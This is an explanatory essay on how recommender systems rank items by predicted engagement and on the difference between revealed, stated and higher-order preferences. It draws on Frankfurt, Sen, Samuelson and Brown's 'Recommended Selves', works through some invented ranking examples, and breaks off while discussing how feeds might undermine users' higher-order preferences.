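# Stated and predicted preferences in recommender systems, and the preferences people have about their own preferences

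## How recommender systems learn what people want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommenders fill social media feeds, news apps and the home pages of streaming services and online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*), so it needs other evidence of what the user wants.

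Recommender systems have mostly learned what people want from their behaviour. Modern recommenders grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, and most still work by finding patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). The large platforms rank mainly by what they predict each person will click, watch or share. Critics say that this serves impulses people do not endorse on reflection, and that platforms should ask people what they want. This criticism combines two separate questions. One is how a system learns about a preference, from what people do or from what they say. The other is what the preference is about, since people have preferences about their own tastes and habits as well as about videos. Systems can often learn people's preferences about their own habits from behaviour, and asking people often fails to reveal them.

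### From millions of items to one screen

Platforms keep the details of their systems secret, but the general design is well known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe a four-stage pipeline, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

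In the first stage, moderation, automated filters look for items that break the law or the platform's policies, and either remove them from the pool or flag them to be ranked lower later. Unlike the later stages, which differ from user to user, moderation typically removes the same items for everybody.

The remaining items, sometimes billions, are still far too many to examine closely, so candidate generation narrows them to roughly 500 that might interest the user. On a feed built around accounts the user follows, the candidates are mostly those accounts' new posts. On a page like YouTube's home page, where following matters less, a small model that needs little compute picks the candidates. Engineers may train it to imitate the larger model used in the next stage.

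To rank the candidates, the system scores each one and sorts them from highest score to lowest. The score is meant to capture the value of showing that item to that user at that moment.

Re-ranking then adjusts the order by considering the list as a whole. The ranking stage scores each item independently, so it can fill the top of a feed with posts about a single political dispute. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos may appear close together. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that less variety may increase engagement in the short term but make the platform worse for the user over a longer period, so re-ranking can also serve long-term engagement. The items left at the top form the slate shown to the user. Any advertisements among them come from a separate recommender.

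Ranking matters even when users have chosen every source themselves, because it determines which posts they see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds, a figure Arvind Narayanan cites in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### The value model

Most of the argument about feeds is an argument about the ranking stage, and specifically about the formula that produces the score. Thorburn and colleagues call this formula the value model. Their simplified version, which Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reprints, looks like this:

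Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this item if the feed shows it, and the other terms work the same way. Dwell time is how long the user stays on the item. Likes, comments, shares and time spent are all engagement signals, which are records of behaviour that a platform uses to train or steer its recommender. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, roughly by working out how similar users have responded to similar posts. The weights above are illustrative. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that real formulas often have hundreds of additional terms or adjustments.

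Recommender systems learn from engagement because it gives feedback on every post. A company may also care about advertising revenue, whether people come back, and perhaps civic life. But these goals are little help in choosing one post out of 500 for one person, because nobody can measure what that single choice does to revenue or civic life. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes engagement as a proxy for these larger goals and says that developers know its limits.

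Platforms that rank by what people do must choose which behaviour to count. They choose differently, with large effects, because different measures of behaviour can lead to different conclusions about what the same people want. YouTube once relied on clicks. In 2011 its engineers learned that someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on video after video and find only fans in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to its recommendations, and it kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20 percent.

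The basic structure has stayed the same through several generations of machine learning. In the code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) estimates the probabilities of engagement, and the final score is still a weighted combination of those probabilities.

People tend to overlook the weights. Data about a user can show how likely she is to share a post, but no amount of it can show that a share is worth ten likes. Somebody at the company has to decide that, or has to pick a goal such as retention and let software search for the weights that serve it best. Companies also revise weights for mundane reasons. For example, if designers enlarge the like button, people press it more often and each like means less. The penalties have even less to do with what the user wants, since the formula above marks down clickbait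 even for a person who may love it. A recommender that ranks items by predicted behaviour therefore always contains value judgements that did not come from its users.

### Revealed and stated preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. These comparisons are not visible, so anyone studying them has to infer them from evidence.

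Choices are one kind of evidence about what people want. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this definition, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. Most economists have not adopted Samuelson's definition, but they still infer preferences from choices, and so do recommenders. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses or does.

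Under Samuelson's rule, a choice ranks an item only against the other options on offer. If someone watches a clip to the end, we can infer that they preferred it to swiping on or closing the app, but not that they preferred it to a documentary the feed never showed. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out more generally that the options open to users restrict what they can do, which makes any inference from their behaviour less reliable.

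The same behaviour can also have different causes. Brown imagines someone scrolling through a feed who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whether the viewer enjoyed the video, hated it but watched anyway, or left it on screen because a spouse started talking.

A stated preference is one that a person expresses when asked, in a survey, a setting, a rating or their own words. Ashton and Franklin mention that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can influence the answer.

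The line between stated and revealed preferences is not sharp. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can read an answer as an introspective report, from someone with privileged access to their own mind, or as more behaviour, since speaking and ticking boxes are things people do. On the second reading, every stated preference is a revealed one. In practice it is enough to ask whether the person was communicating a preference or just using the app, though some cases are still awkward. Cunningham and colleagues class a like as engagement, along with clicks and watch time. They class "see less like this" as a user control, a setting that changes what appears later, but note that platforms have used similar wording in surveys. A like is surely a small statement too, but it counts as engagement here because platforms treat it that way.

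### Preferences about preferences

The terms "revealed" and "stated" describe the evidence for a preference but leave open what the preference is about. The usual starting point for that question is a 1971 paper on free will by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is narrower: it is a desire that some first-order desire actually move one to act. He needs this narrower category for cases like that of a doctor who wants to feel what his addicted patients feel, in order to understand them, but doesn't want to be moved to take the drug.

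Frankfurt's best-known character is the unwilling addict, who craves the drug and takes it but doesn't want the craving to lead him to act. When it does, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt compares him with a wanton addict, who has the craving but no view about whether to act on it, and a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. All three take the drug, so an observer who recorded only that fact could not tell them apart. This is the root of the worry about recommenders that learn from behaviour.

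Preferences, like desires, can be lower-order or higher-order. A lower-order preference is about things or activities, such as wanting to watch the next clip. A higher-order preference is about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to be drawn to such clips. One person can easily have both at once. Ashton and Franklin, who call higher-order preferences "meta-preferences", use the term "guilty pleasure" for cases like enjoying a film and wishing one did not. A person can also dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. The two levels can also agree, as when someone likes a thing and is glad to like it.

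They add that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to be rid of it in future, which matters for any system meant to help people change. A preference about how one's tastes should develop is separate. For example, one of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A recommender would help this person by shifting their tastes towards mushrooms but not by shifting them away, and measuring only the size of the shift would miss the difference.

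These definitions don't imply that higher-order preferences are more important or more authentic than lower-order ones. Frankfurt's critics dispute that claim, which needs its own argument.

The two distinctions cross. These four invented cases fill the four possible combinations:

| | Lower-order preference | Higher-order preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Revealed by behaviour** | Watching football clips to the end | Installing a time limit on a video app |
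| **Stated when asked** | Typing "more football" into a settings box | Answering "I wish football gossip did not tempt me so much" |

A platform that replaced watch time with a box marked "What would you like to see more of?" would be using completely different evidence. It might still learn nothing about what its users think of their own habits, because an answer such as "More football" is explicit but only about football.

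The time limit is the opposite case. Nobody asked the user anything, but setting a limit makes little sense unless she expects to want another clip at eleven at night and would rather that wish not determine what she does. In a 2022 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown discusses, most participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them, even without any incentive. A time limit is good but inconclusive evidence of a higher-order preference, because she may simply prefer sleep to videos, which is a lower-order preference, and have found a convenient way to act on it. Behaviour can express a higher-order preference, but identifying one usually requires some interpretation.

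A reflective preference is one that a person holds after considering their goals and values. Reflective preferences are often conflated with higher-order ones, but they can be of either order. Someone who thinks hard about how to spend their evenings and concludes that chess lectures are better than game shows has a reflective preference that is lower-order, because it is about the lectures and game shows themselves. Someone who feels briefly embarrassed at enjoying a game show because a colleague sneered at it has a higher-order preference with hardly any reflection behind it. Brown conflates the two ideas by describing first-order desires as unreflective and second-order desires as the ones we reflectively endorse, whereas Frankfurt defines a second-order desire only as a desire about a desire.

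Reflective preferences need not be stated either. People may think a question through without telling anyone, or state a preference without much thought, as when they tap four stars on the way to the next video. Philosophers sometimes set a far higher standard, such as Richard Arneson's "ideally considered preferences", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. The entry also says there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be for any actual person. So a platform that promises to serve reflective preferences is promising to serve something that neither clicks nor survey answers record directly.

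### What a system learns from and what it predicts

People commonly divide recommenders into those that predict and those that ask. This division does not survive a look at how platforms use surveys.

A predictive model takes in information, called the signal, and estimates a quantity, called the target. In the simplified value model, both are behaviour. The model uses past clicks and comments to estimate the probabilities of future ones. The target can also be a user's answer to a question. Netflix's recommender, for example, originally suggested films that the user was likely to rate highly on a scale of one to five, and in 2006 the company offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of those ratings.

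YouTube measures what it calls "valued watchtime" by asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as valued. Most people never see or answer a survey on most videos, so the company trained a model on the answers it does get to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions against them.

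Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows how much the signal a recommender uses can differ from the target it predicts. Facebook Reels, the company's short-video feed, asks a random sample of users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Meta reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small additional model to predict it, using inputs that include the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour. The predicted probability that the video satisfies the user then enters the final value formula as one more term. Users who have never answered a survey therefore get a feed sorted partly by how the system predicts they would have answered, which it infers largely from what they and others did.

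A stated-preference algorithm can be defined as a recommender that ranks items by what users say they want, or by predictions of what they would say. The survey term in the ranking formula fits this definition, but most of the other terms do not. It seems better to treat the difference between predictive and stated-preference algorithms as one of degree, according to how much weight the predicted survey answers carry. Cunningham and colleagues remark that predicting survey answers is "no different in principle from predicting engagement". The practice is common, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind their paper were already using such surveys.

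A system can also do the reverse and use stated preferences to predict behaviour, which is easier to mistake for respect for the user's wishes. Suppose an app asks new users to choose topics, and one of them picks cooking. If the system uses this answer only to improve its forecast of watch time, its target is still behaviour. The forecast will shift towards celebrity quarrels if that person spends a long time watching them, despite having chosen cooking at sign-up.

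Meta compared its model for predicting survey answers with the rules of thumb it had previously used to guess users' interests. Users agreed with 48.3 percent of the video matches picked by the old rules and 63.2 percent of those picked by the new model. The share of real matches that the system found rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. These gains are substantial, but more than a third of the new model's picks were still wrong. The 48.3 percent figure matters more for the debate about behaviour, because it means that, by users' own account, Meta's earlier guesses about their interests were wrong slightly more often than they were right.

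### Two clips and one extra term

An invented example shows how such a term affects a feed. Two clips compete for the top position, one of strangers quarrelling in a car park and the other a tutorial on repairing a bicycle. The system uses the simplified value model above, with dwell time measured in minutes, and no penalties apply.

| Term | Weight | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: points | Tutorial: prediction | Tutorial: points |
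|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| **Total** | | | **3.20** | | **1.95** |

The quarrel scores well above the tutorial, even though the user is twice as likely to press "like" on the tutorial. Most of the lead comes from dwell time, and most of the rest comes from comments.

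One possible remedy is to adjust the weights on behaviour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts in 2021. In this example, the same change would still rank the quarrel first, by 2.10 to 1.40, because people would still stop to look at it.

Now suppose that the platform also predicts whether the user, if asked, would call each clip worth their time. The predicted chance is 0.2 for the quarrel and 0.8 for the tutorial. The new term gets a weight, w, and the totals become:

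Quarrel = 3.20 + 0.2w

Tutorial = 1.95 + 0.8w

The tutorial ranks above the quarrel when 0.6w is greater than 1.25, or when w is above about 2.1. At a weight of 2, the quarrel still leads by 3.60 to 3.55. At a weight of 3, the tutorial leads by 4.35 to 3.80. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the order of the feed depends on how much weight the company gives to a "yes, worth my time."

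The required weight also depends on how well the model distinguishes the clips. One platform told the workshop that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A weak model tends to produce guesses close to the average. If it gave the quarrel 0.45 and the tutorial 0.55, the weight would have to exceed 12.5 to change their order. A company that chose a weight of 3 could truthfully announce that it now took users' opinions into account, even though the order of these two clips had not changed.

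The added term predicts a stated preference, which is lower-order because it is about the clip rather than the user's own preferences. The user may well thoroughly enjoy the quarrel, say it was worth the time, and still wish that quarrels bored them. A system could try to predict that wish too, but it would first have to ask some users a different question, about what they want to enjoy.

In the example, the platform gives up 1.25 points of predicted engagement whenever it puts the tutorial on top. Meta's experience suggests that the actual loss can be smaller, or that engagement can even rise. In its tests with more than 10 million users, adding the survey score raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. The value model scores one showing of one item, so its scores can leave out the effect of a better feed on what people do later. However,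 Meta gave well-matched videos only a modest boost, so its result does not show what would happen to engagement if predicted answers outweighed everything else.

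## The case for inferring preferences from behaviour

Economists defended inferring people's preferences from their choices long before recommender systems existed. Earlier economists had mostly explained decisions by the pleasure people sought from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and Paul Samuelson offered a radical answer to that problem by proposing to define preference by choice. He wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that person better off.

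A hypothetical household spends £30 in January on ten loaves of bread at £2 each and ten bottles of milk at £1 each. In February bread falls to £1 and milk rises to £2, and the household spends £30 on fourteen loaves and eight bottles. It could have bought January's basket again for the same £30, but it chose a different one. February's basket would have cost £36 in January, more than the household spent. We can therefore infer from prices and purchases alone that the household is at least as well off in February as it was in January.

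The method can also fail to identify a preference. If the household had bought eight loaves and eleven bottles in February, it would have passed over the other month's basket in each month despite being able to afford it, and the two purchases would imply opposite preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory treats consistency as a property of choice itself, without reference to any underlying motivation. That suits the builders of recommender systems well, because they have an enormous record of choices and almost no record of motives.

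### Why economists distrust what people say

In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines someone who constantly says he loves classical music, but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Most people would trust his listening history over what he says. Stafford also gives more everyday examples, such as diners who say they would pay extra for healthy food but order the cheap burger every time.

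One reason to infer preferences from behaviour is that people can say they love concertos without giving up any time, whereas listening to concertos takes hours they could have spent on something else. People also tend to report what sounds respectable. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, which the economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 post on Econlib, defines as a propensity to "lie when the truth sounds bad". Caplan's example is the excuse "I can't come to your party", which is almost always false when taken literally. The speaker could come but would rather not, and saying "I can't" is kinder.

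This bias may not distort what people type into a settings box. Mario Rizzo, commenting on another of Caplan's posts (Econlib, 2014), asked whether it is a bias in the usual sense, since people deceive others only to the extent that the truth would do them more harm than good. People have little to lose by admitting to software that they like celebrity gossip. But Caplan also worries that the polite falsehoods we tell others eventually corrupt our own thinking. If he is right, people could answer a private survey sincerely and still describe themselves as more high-minded than they are when they use the app.

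### What engineers gain from behaviour

Even honest answers would be hard to collect in sufficient numbers. A typical ranking system chooses among about 500 candidate items. If the user had to rate each one, at five seconds per item, the job would take nearly 42 minutes before the first screen appeared, and new posts would arrive in the meantime. Platforms also offer controls, but many users ignore them. Clicks and viewing times require no extra effort from the user, and they accumulate for every item that anybody sees.

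Behaviour can also reveal tastes that people have no words for. A survey has to name its categories in advance, but a model can find patterns in behaviour without naming them, including patterns in details that a questionnaire would be unlikely to cover. Brown cites an example from Milano, Taddeo and Floridi in which knowing that a group of users recently bought a novelty sweater is more useful to a recommender than knowing their age or gender.

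The same ability can make users uncomfortable. In 2018 Black users of Netflix reported that the service seemed to tailor its recommendations to their race, since the films it recommended often featured several Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Brown treats the pattern as an unintended effect of optimising for engagement, in which the system found a grouping that served that goal, though no one had specified it.

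Asking people what they want can also create a preference they did not have before. Brown mentions research by the psychologist Paul Slovic on preferences that people construct only when someone asks about them, and illustrates it with a discontented lawyer who starts wanting to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the law. A painter's life may suit her, but a platform that asks "Do you want more educational videos?" cannot assume that users already had the preference they report.

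These are good reasons to use behaviour as a signal, but much weaker reasons to use it as the target. A model that predicts survey answers from behaviour, as Meta's does, also covers items nobody was asked about, requires no effort from most users, and can exploit patterns that have no name. Anyone who wants a feed to maximise predicted clicks and viewing time instead of predicted survey answers needs to show that clicks and viewing time are closer to what people want than the answers are.

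### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown mainly criticises predictive feeds, arguing that they frustrate users' second-order desires, but *Recommended Selves* also contains an argument in favour of these feeds. It starts from the fact that people do not always know what they want, and is meant to show that their behaviour can be a better guide to their preferences than what they say.

Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been in a monogamous relationship with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men now plays little part in his life. Then he notices that many of his social media recommendations are aimed at LGBTQ+ people, and concludes that he must be behaving like one of them. This makes him want to present himself as a member of that community and explore his bisexuality.

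Hao already knew that he was bisexual, but Ellie House, a real BBC journalist whose story Brown also tells, did not know that she was. She realised it after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown compares this with learning about oneself from a candid friend or a sister. Other people sometimes notice things about us that we have missed, and our online behaviour can reveal things that we never tell them.

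A feed based only on requests might never have prompted House to reflect. Brown points out that if a music service had asked House what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she would have been unlikely to ask for sapphic music. A stated-preference algorithm can serve tastes people can report, but the valuable recommendation here concerned something House could not yet have reported.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind in this way. *Listening to algorithms* (2024) compares the practice with the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law. A court that treats a defendant as dangerous because similar people reoffended is judging the defendant as a member of a group, and the defendant seems entitled to be treated as an exception. Doyle thinks we have a similar entitlement regarding our own minds, because what we believe, desire and intend is up to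 us. This argument draws on agentialism, roughly the view that we have authority about our own attitudes because of our role in forming them. One of Doyle's examples, as Brown reports it, is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that predicted its wearer's emotions from tone of voice. It would be absurd for a wearer to announce, on the basis of the band's prediction, that they are angry.

Brown replies that neither Hao nor House defers to an algorithm in that way. They use the recommendations as prompts for questions that only they can answer, such as "Could I be bisexual?" Doyle restricts the objection to cases of "pure deference", where someone accepts the output at face value. Brown adds that reasoning from groups to oneself can be sensible. A person deciding whether to have a child may reasonably want to know how parenthood has gone for people with similar lives and personalities, although philosophers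 dispute how much such evidence can help with experiences that change a person.

The reply seems right about Hao and House, but it is a much weaker defence of the platform. A user can treat a recommendation as a question, whereas a company that ranks purely by predicted behaviour acts on the generalisation directly. Nobody asks the user whether she is an exception, and she can become one only by behaving differently, which is hard when the feed never shows her the relevant items. *Better than they know themselves?* gives a related reason for caution, arguing that algorithms may capture a vast amount about people and still miss how those people relate to themselves, which is part of what makes them who they are.

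Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from their recommendations. Hao may be getting his because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population. In another of Brown's cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. If she saw the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, she has distanced herself from her family because of a mistake. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means.

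House's story is a single case, and people whom a feed has misled about themselves are less likely to write an article about it. The story shows that behaviour can lead to a discovery that a request would have missed, but not that maximising engagement is a good way to produce such discoveries. A reviewer in the New Statesman worries about the opposite result, a closed world in which everything resembles something the user already likes. Brown's remedy is to tell users what the system has noticed and ask whether they would like more of it, which keeps the benefit of learning from behaviour and leaves the decision to the user.

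### Are stated ideals just self-flattery?

The New Statesman's reviewer also describes a more familiar situation, in which they dutifully add improving documentaries and subtitled dramas to a "dusty queue" on the BBC's iPlayer, and then Netflix offers them campy reality shows. "The system works, though," the reviewer admits. On the anti-paternalist view, the reality shows are what the reviewer wants, and the queue reflects their self-image.

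Part of the appeal of this view is moral. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) notes that economists who derive preferences from observed choices can claim humility, because they don't presume to know other people's interests better than those people do. An engineer who counts views likewise doesn't have to decide whether documentaries are better than reality shows. This humility has limits in practice, since somebody at the platform still decides how much weight a share gets relative to a like. But the alternative can look worse if it means that a company overrides its users' choices based on what they ought to want.

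Caplan makes the boldest version of the argument. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), a reply to Caplan, begins with a summary of his position that he endorses. Someone may not buy a Ferrari because they can't afford one or because they don't want one. Physical disease resembles the first case, since a paralysed person cannot run a marathon however much she wants to. But nothing obvious prevents an alcoholic from giving up drink, so Caplan classes the drinking as a preference. He treats "I can't stop drinking" as the same kind of statement as "I can't come to your party". The argument extends easily to a person who can't stop scrolling, since nothing obvious prevents anyone from closing an app.

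Caplan also proposes testing whether people really want to change their habits by checking whether they pay for help. On the website StickK, users pledge money that they forfeit if they break a promise to themselves. In a 2014 Econlib post, Caplan reported that the site had about $17 million in pledges and took credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. These figures are large for a start-up but small compared with the number of people who say they want to quit something. He doubts that a smoker who won't put up with a weekly cheek swab to enforce a pledge cares much about quitting. Caplan concludes that there is little demand for self-control, and that people with disapproved habits say they want to change partly because they are expected to and because it can win them sympathy even if they don't change.

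The test is worth running, but its result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A smoker who refuses the swab shows only that quitting isn't worth the swab, the pledge and the struggle combined. One reader of the post pointed to Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members weigh themselves in front of other people. More people also seem to adopt less demanding commitment devices, such as the screen-time limits that most participants adopted in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment. By Caplan's own standard, choosing to adopt a limit is evidence that people mean what they say.

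The argument that nothing prevents the alcoholic from stopping would also make flu a mere preference. As Matt Skene replied under Caplan's 2016 post, people with a high fever could nearly always drag themselves to work if they had to, but they stay at home because the fever makes it harder to go. Another reader, Robinson, compared Caplan to someone born unable to feel pain who decides that other people say "ouch" to get sympathy.

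Some of the gap between what people say and what they do may also arise because they sincerely want something but expect their own choice to make little difference. In Bet On It's *The Public Goods Model vs. Social Desirability Bias*, Caplan imagines a good that everyone calls vital and nobody buys. Most economists would say that people value it but hope others will pay. Caplan answers that social desirability bias fits the same facts equally well. That is a fair point, but it also means that those facts can't rule out the economists' explanation. Stafford mentions people who say they want independent bookshops in town and then order their books online. They may be flattering themselves, or they may sincerely want the shops and know that one order won't save them. Similarly, someone can sincerely want a less angry social network and still read the angry posts, because ignoring them would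 hardly change what other people write.

Choices also depend on what people know about their options. Stafford retells George Akerlof's 1970 example of a used-car market, where sellers want at least $14,000 for a sound car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects. Buyers would pay those prices but can't tell the cars apart. A buyer who thinks the odds are even might offer $12,000, which no owner of a sound car will accept, so only defective cars sell. These purchases don't show that buyers prefer defective cars. A viewer choosing between two thumbnails has a similar problem, because she can't tell whether a video is good until she clicks on it, and by then the platform has recorded the click.

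Critics of inferring preferences from behaviour can also overreach. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. This method assumes that a rational agent exists inside a psychological shell, and the paper finds no good basis for that assumption. The person who leaves documentaries unwatched in her Netflix queue may want both those and the programmes she watches instead, on different evenings and for different reasons, and have no settled ranking of the two. So it would be a mistake to assume that she really prefers documentaries and that Netflix has led her astray.

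### The smoker and the twelve seconds

In papers published in 1973 and 1977, the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices alone cannot tell us what a person prefers. Brown illustrates this with a smoker. Someone watching him light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen wrote that we need other sources of information, "including introspection and discussion", to learn what people prefer.

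Sen objected partly that economists expected one preference ranking to serve too many purposes. In a passage quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he lists four: to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe his actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". His *Rational Fools* (1977) contrasts sympathy, where we help others because their suffering upsets us, with commitment, where we act on a principle even when doing so somewhat reduces our own welfare. To account for commitment, Sen proposed adding "metarankings", which are rankings of preference rankings and so closely related to higher-order preferences.

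A platform that ranks by watch time and says that it is giving people what they want is using one ranking for at least two of Sen's four jobs, describing viewers' choices and representing their welfare. The forecast may describe choices very accurately, but improving its accuracy doesn't show whether it also represents welfare.

Sen has been accused of paternalism for such doubts. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, criticises his idea of adaptive preference, which is that people living under oppressive conditions may come to accept them, so their choices are a poor guide to their interests. An outsider could certainly abuse that idea. But if the problem is that a choice has several possible explanations, asking the person which is correct is hardly paternalistic. Adaptive preference isn't an argument for surveys either, since people who have lowered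 their expectations will probably report those lowered expectations.

Sen's point also applies to Brown's viewer who stops at a video for twelve seconds. Brown lists possible explanations for the pause, and what the system should recommend next depends on which one is correct.

| Why the viewer stayed for twelve seconds | What the viewer would like next |
|---|---|
| Enjoys videos of this kind | More of them |
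| It caught the eye, and the viewer is indifferent between the two kinds | Either kind |
| It caught the eye, but the viewer thinks such videos a waste of time | Videos like the one skipped |
| It caught the eye, but the viewer thinks both kinds a waste of time | Something else entirely |
| A spouse started talking | Impossible to tell |
| Hate-watched it | No more of them |

Brown uses the list to argue that behaviour does not reveal second-order desires. But most of the rows concern what the viewer wants to watch, which is a lower-order preference, so the list supports the broader conclusion that the platform can get lower-order preferences wrong too.

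More data would help with some rows but not others. A spouse is about as likely to interrupt a cookery clip as a video of a quarrel, so the interruptions mostly cancel out over thousands of views. Hate-watching does not cancel out, because certain videos provoke it repeatedly. The pull of eye-catching videos that the viewer thinks worthless also persists. More viewing times will let the system predict more accurately that this viewer will stop at such videos, but will not show why. Other behaviour, such as blocking the account afterwards, may narrow down the reason, but there are formal limits to such inference.

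Behaviour is evidence of what people prefer, and often better evidence than their boasts about their tastes. A music service would serve a user badly if it ignored his 847 hours of Taylor Swift because he had praised concertos. But the hours don't show whether he loves the songs, plays them to get through the ironing, or shares the account with his daughter. The service can predict his next play without that information, but needs it to recommend music for an evening when he isn't ironing.

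## The case that predictive feeds undermine higher-order preferences

Brown argues that feeds ranked by predicted behaviour encourage people to act on desires they wish they didn't have. On Brown's account, part of being authentic is "volitional alignment", which means acting on desires one wholeheartedly endorses. A lawyer who would rather be a painter lacks it, because she wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day but doesn't endorse that desire.

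Critics often accuse platforms of manipulating their users or getting them addicted. Brown discusses both charges, and mentions a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "stressed" or "defeated", which could help advertisers target them. But Brown thinks there is a deeper problem, which would remain even if no company exploited anybody's weaknesses. The argument runs roughly as follows:

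1. Social media feeds choose what to show mainly on the basis of engagement signals.
2. These signals correlate poorly with users' second-order desires.
3. A recommender cannot track desires that it has no way of inferring from its data.
4. So feeds foster misalignment between what people do and what they want to want, and they do so by design.

Brown supports the second premise with Sen's smoker and the twelve-second viewer, adding that nobody carefully decides to watch a flashy video for a few seconds. These examples don't show how often the same behaviour accompanies different second-order desires, as the claim that they "correlate poorly" requires. If nine in ten people who linger on a video are content to like such videos, a platform that assumed they all were would be wrong about only one in ten. Brown's main evidence on frequency is the screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and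 Song, which concerns how long people use their phones, not which posts they wish they didn't like.

Brown borrows an example from Schuster and Lazar's *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024). Someone may be unable to resist headlines like "she was famous in the 90s, see what she looks like now", yet have a higher-order preference not to be drawn to them, because they care about being productive and well informed. A system that relies on clicks will keep showing them these headlines.

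Another of Schuster and Lazar's cases isolates the higher-order preference better. A user reads every post from a depressed friend because she can't get enough of the drama in the friend's life. She dislikes this about herself and wishes she read the posts out of concern. The feed already shows her the posts she thinks she ought to read, so reordering it wouldn't help. She objects to her reason for reading them, which the platform doesn't record.

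Krook and Blockx (2023) make a bolder claim in *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement*. They write that recommenders "may not allow for the formation of second-order desires", because they rely on a "voyeuristic mode" of engagement instead of active wanting. They warn that recommenders could come to control their users by bypassing these desires.

### Three meanings of "undermine"

These authors describe different kinds of harm. A feed could undermine a higher-order preference in at least three ways, and each would take different evidence to show.

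| What the feed does | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to track the higher-order preference | Two people watch the same quarrels, one gladly and one with regret, and get the same feed | What users say they wish they wanted, compared with what the feed shows them |
| Strengthens the desire that the preference opposes | The reluctant viewer's appetite for quarrels grows | The strength of the appetite before and after, with a comparison group on a different feed |
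| Changes the higher-order preference or stops it forming | The reluctant viewer stops minding, or never asks herself whether she minds | The higher-order preference itself, measured over time, with a comparison group |

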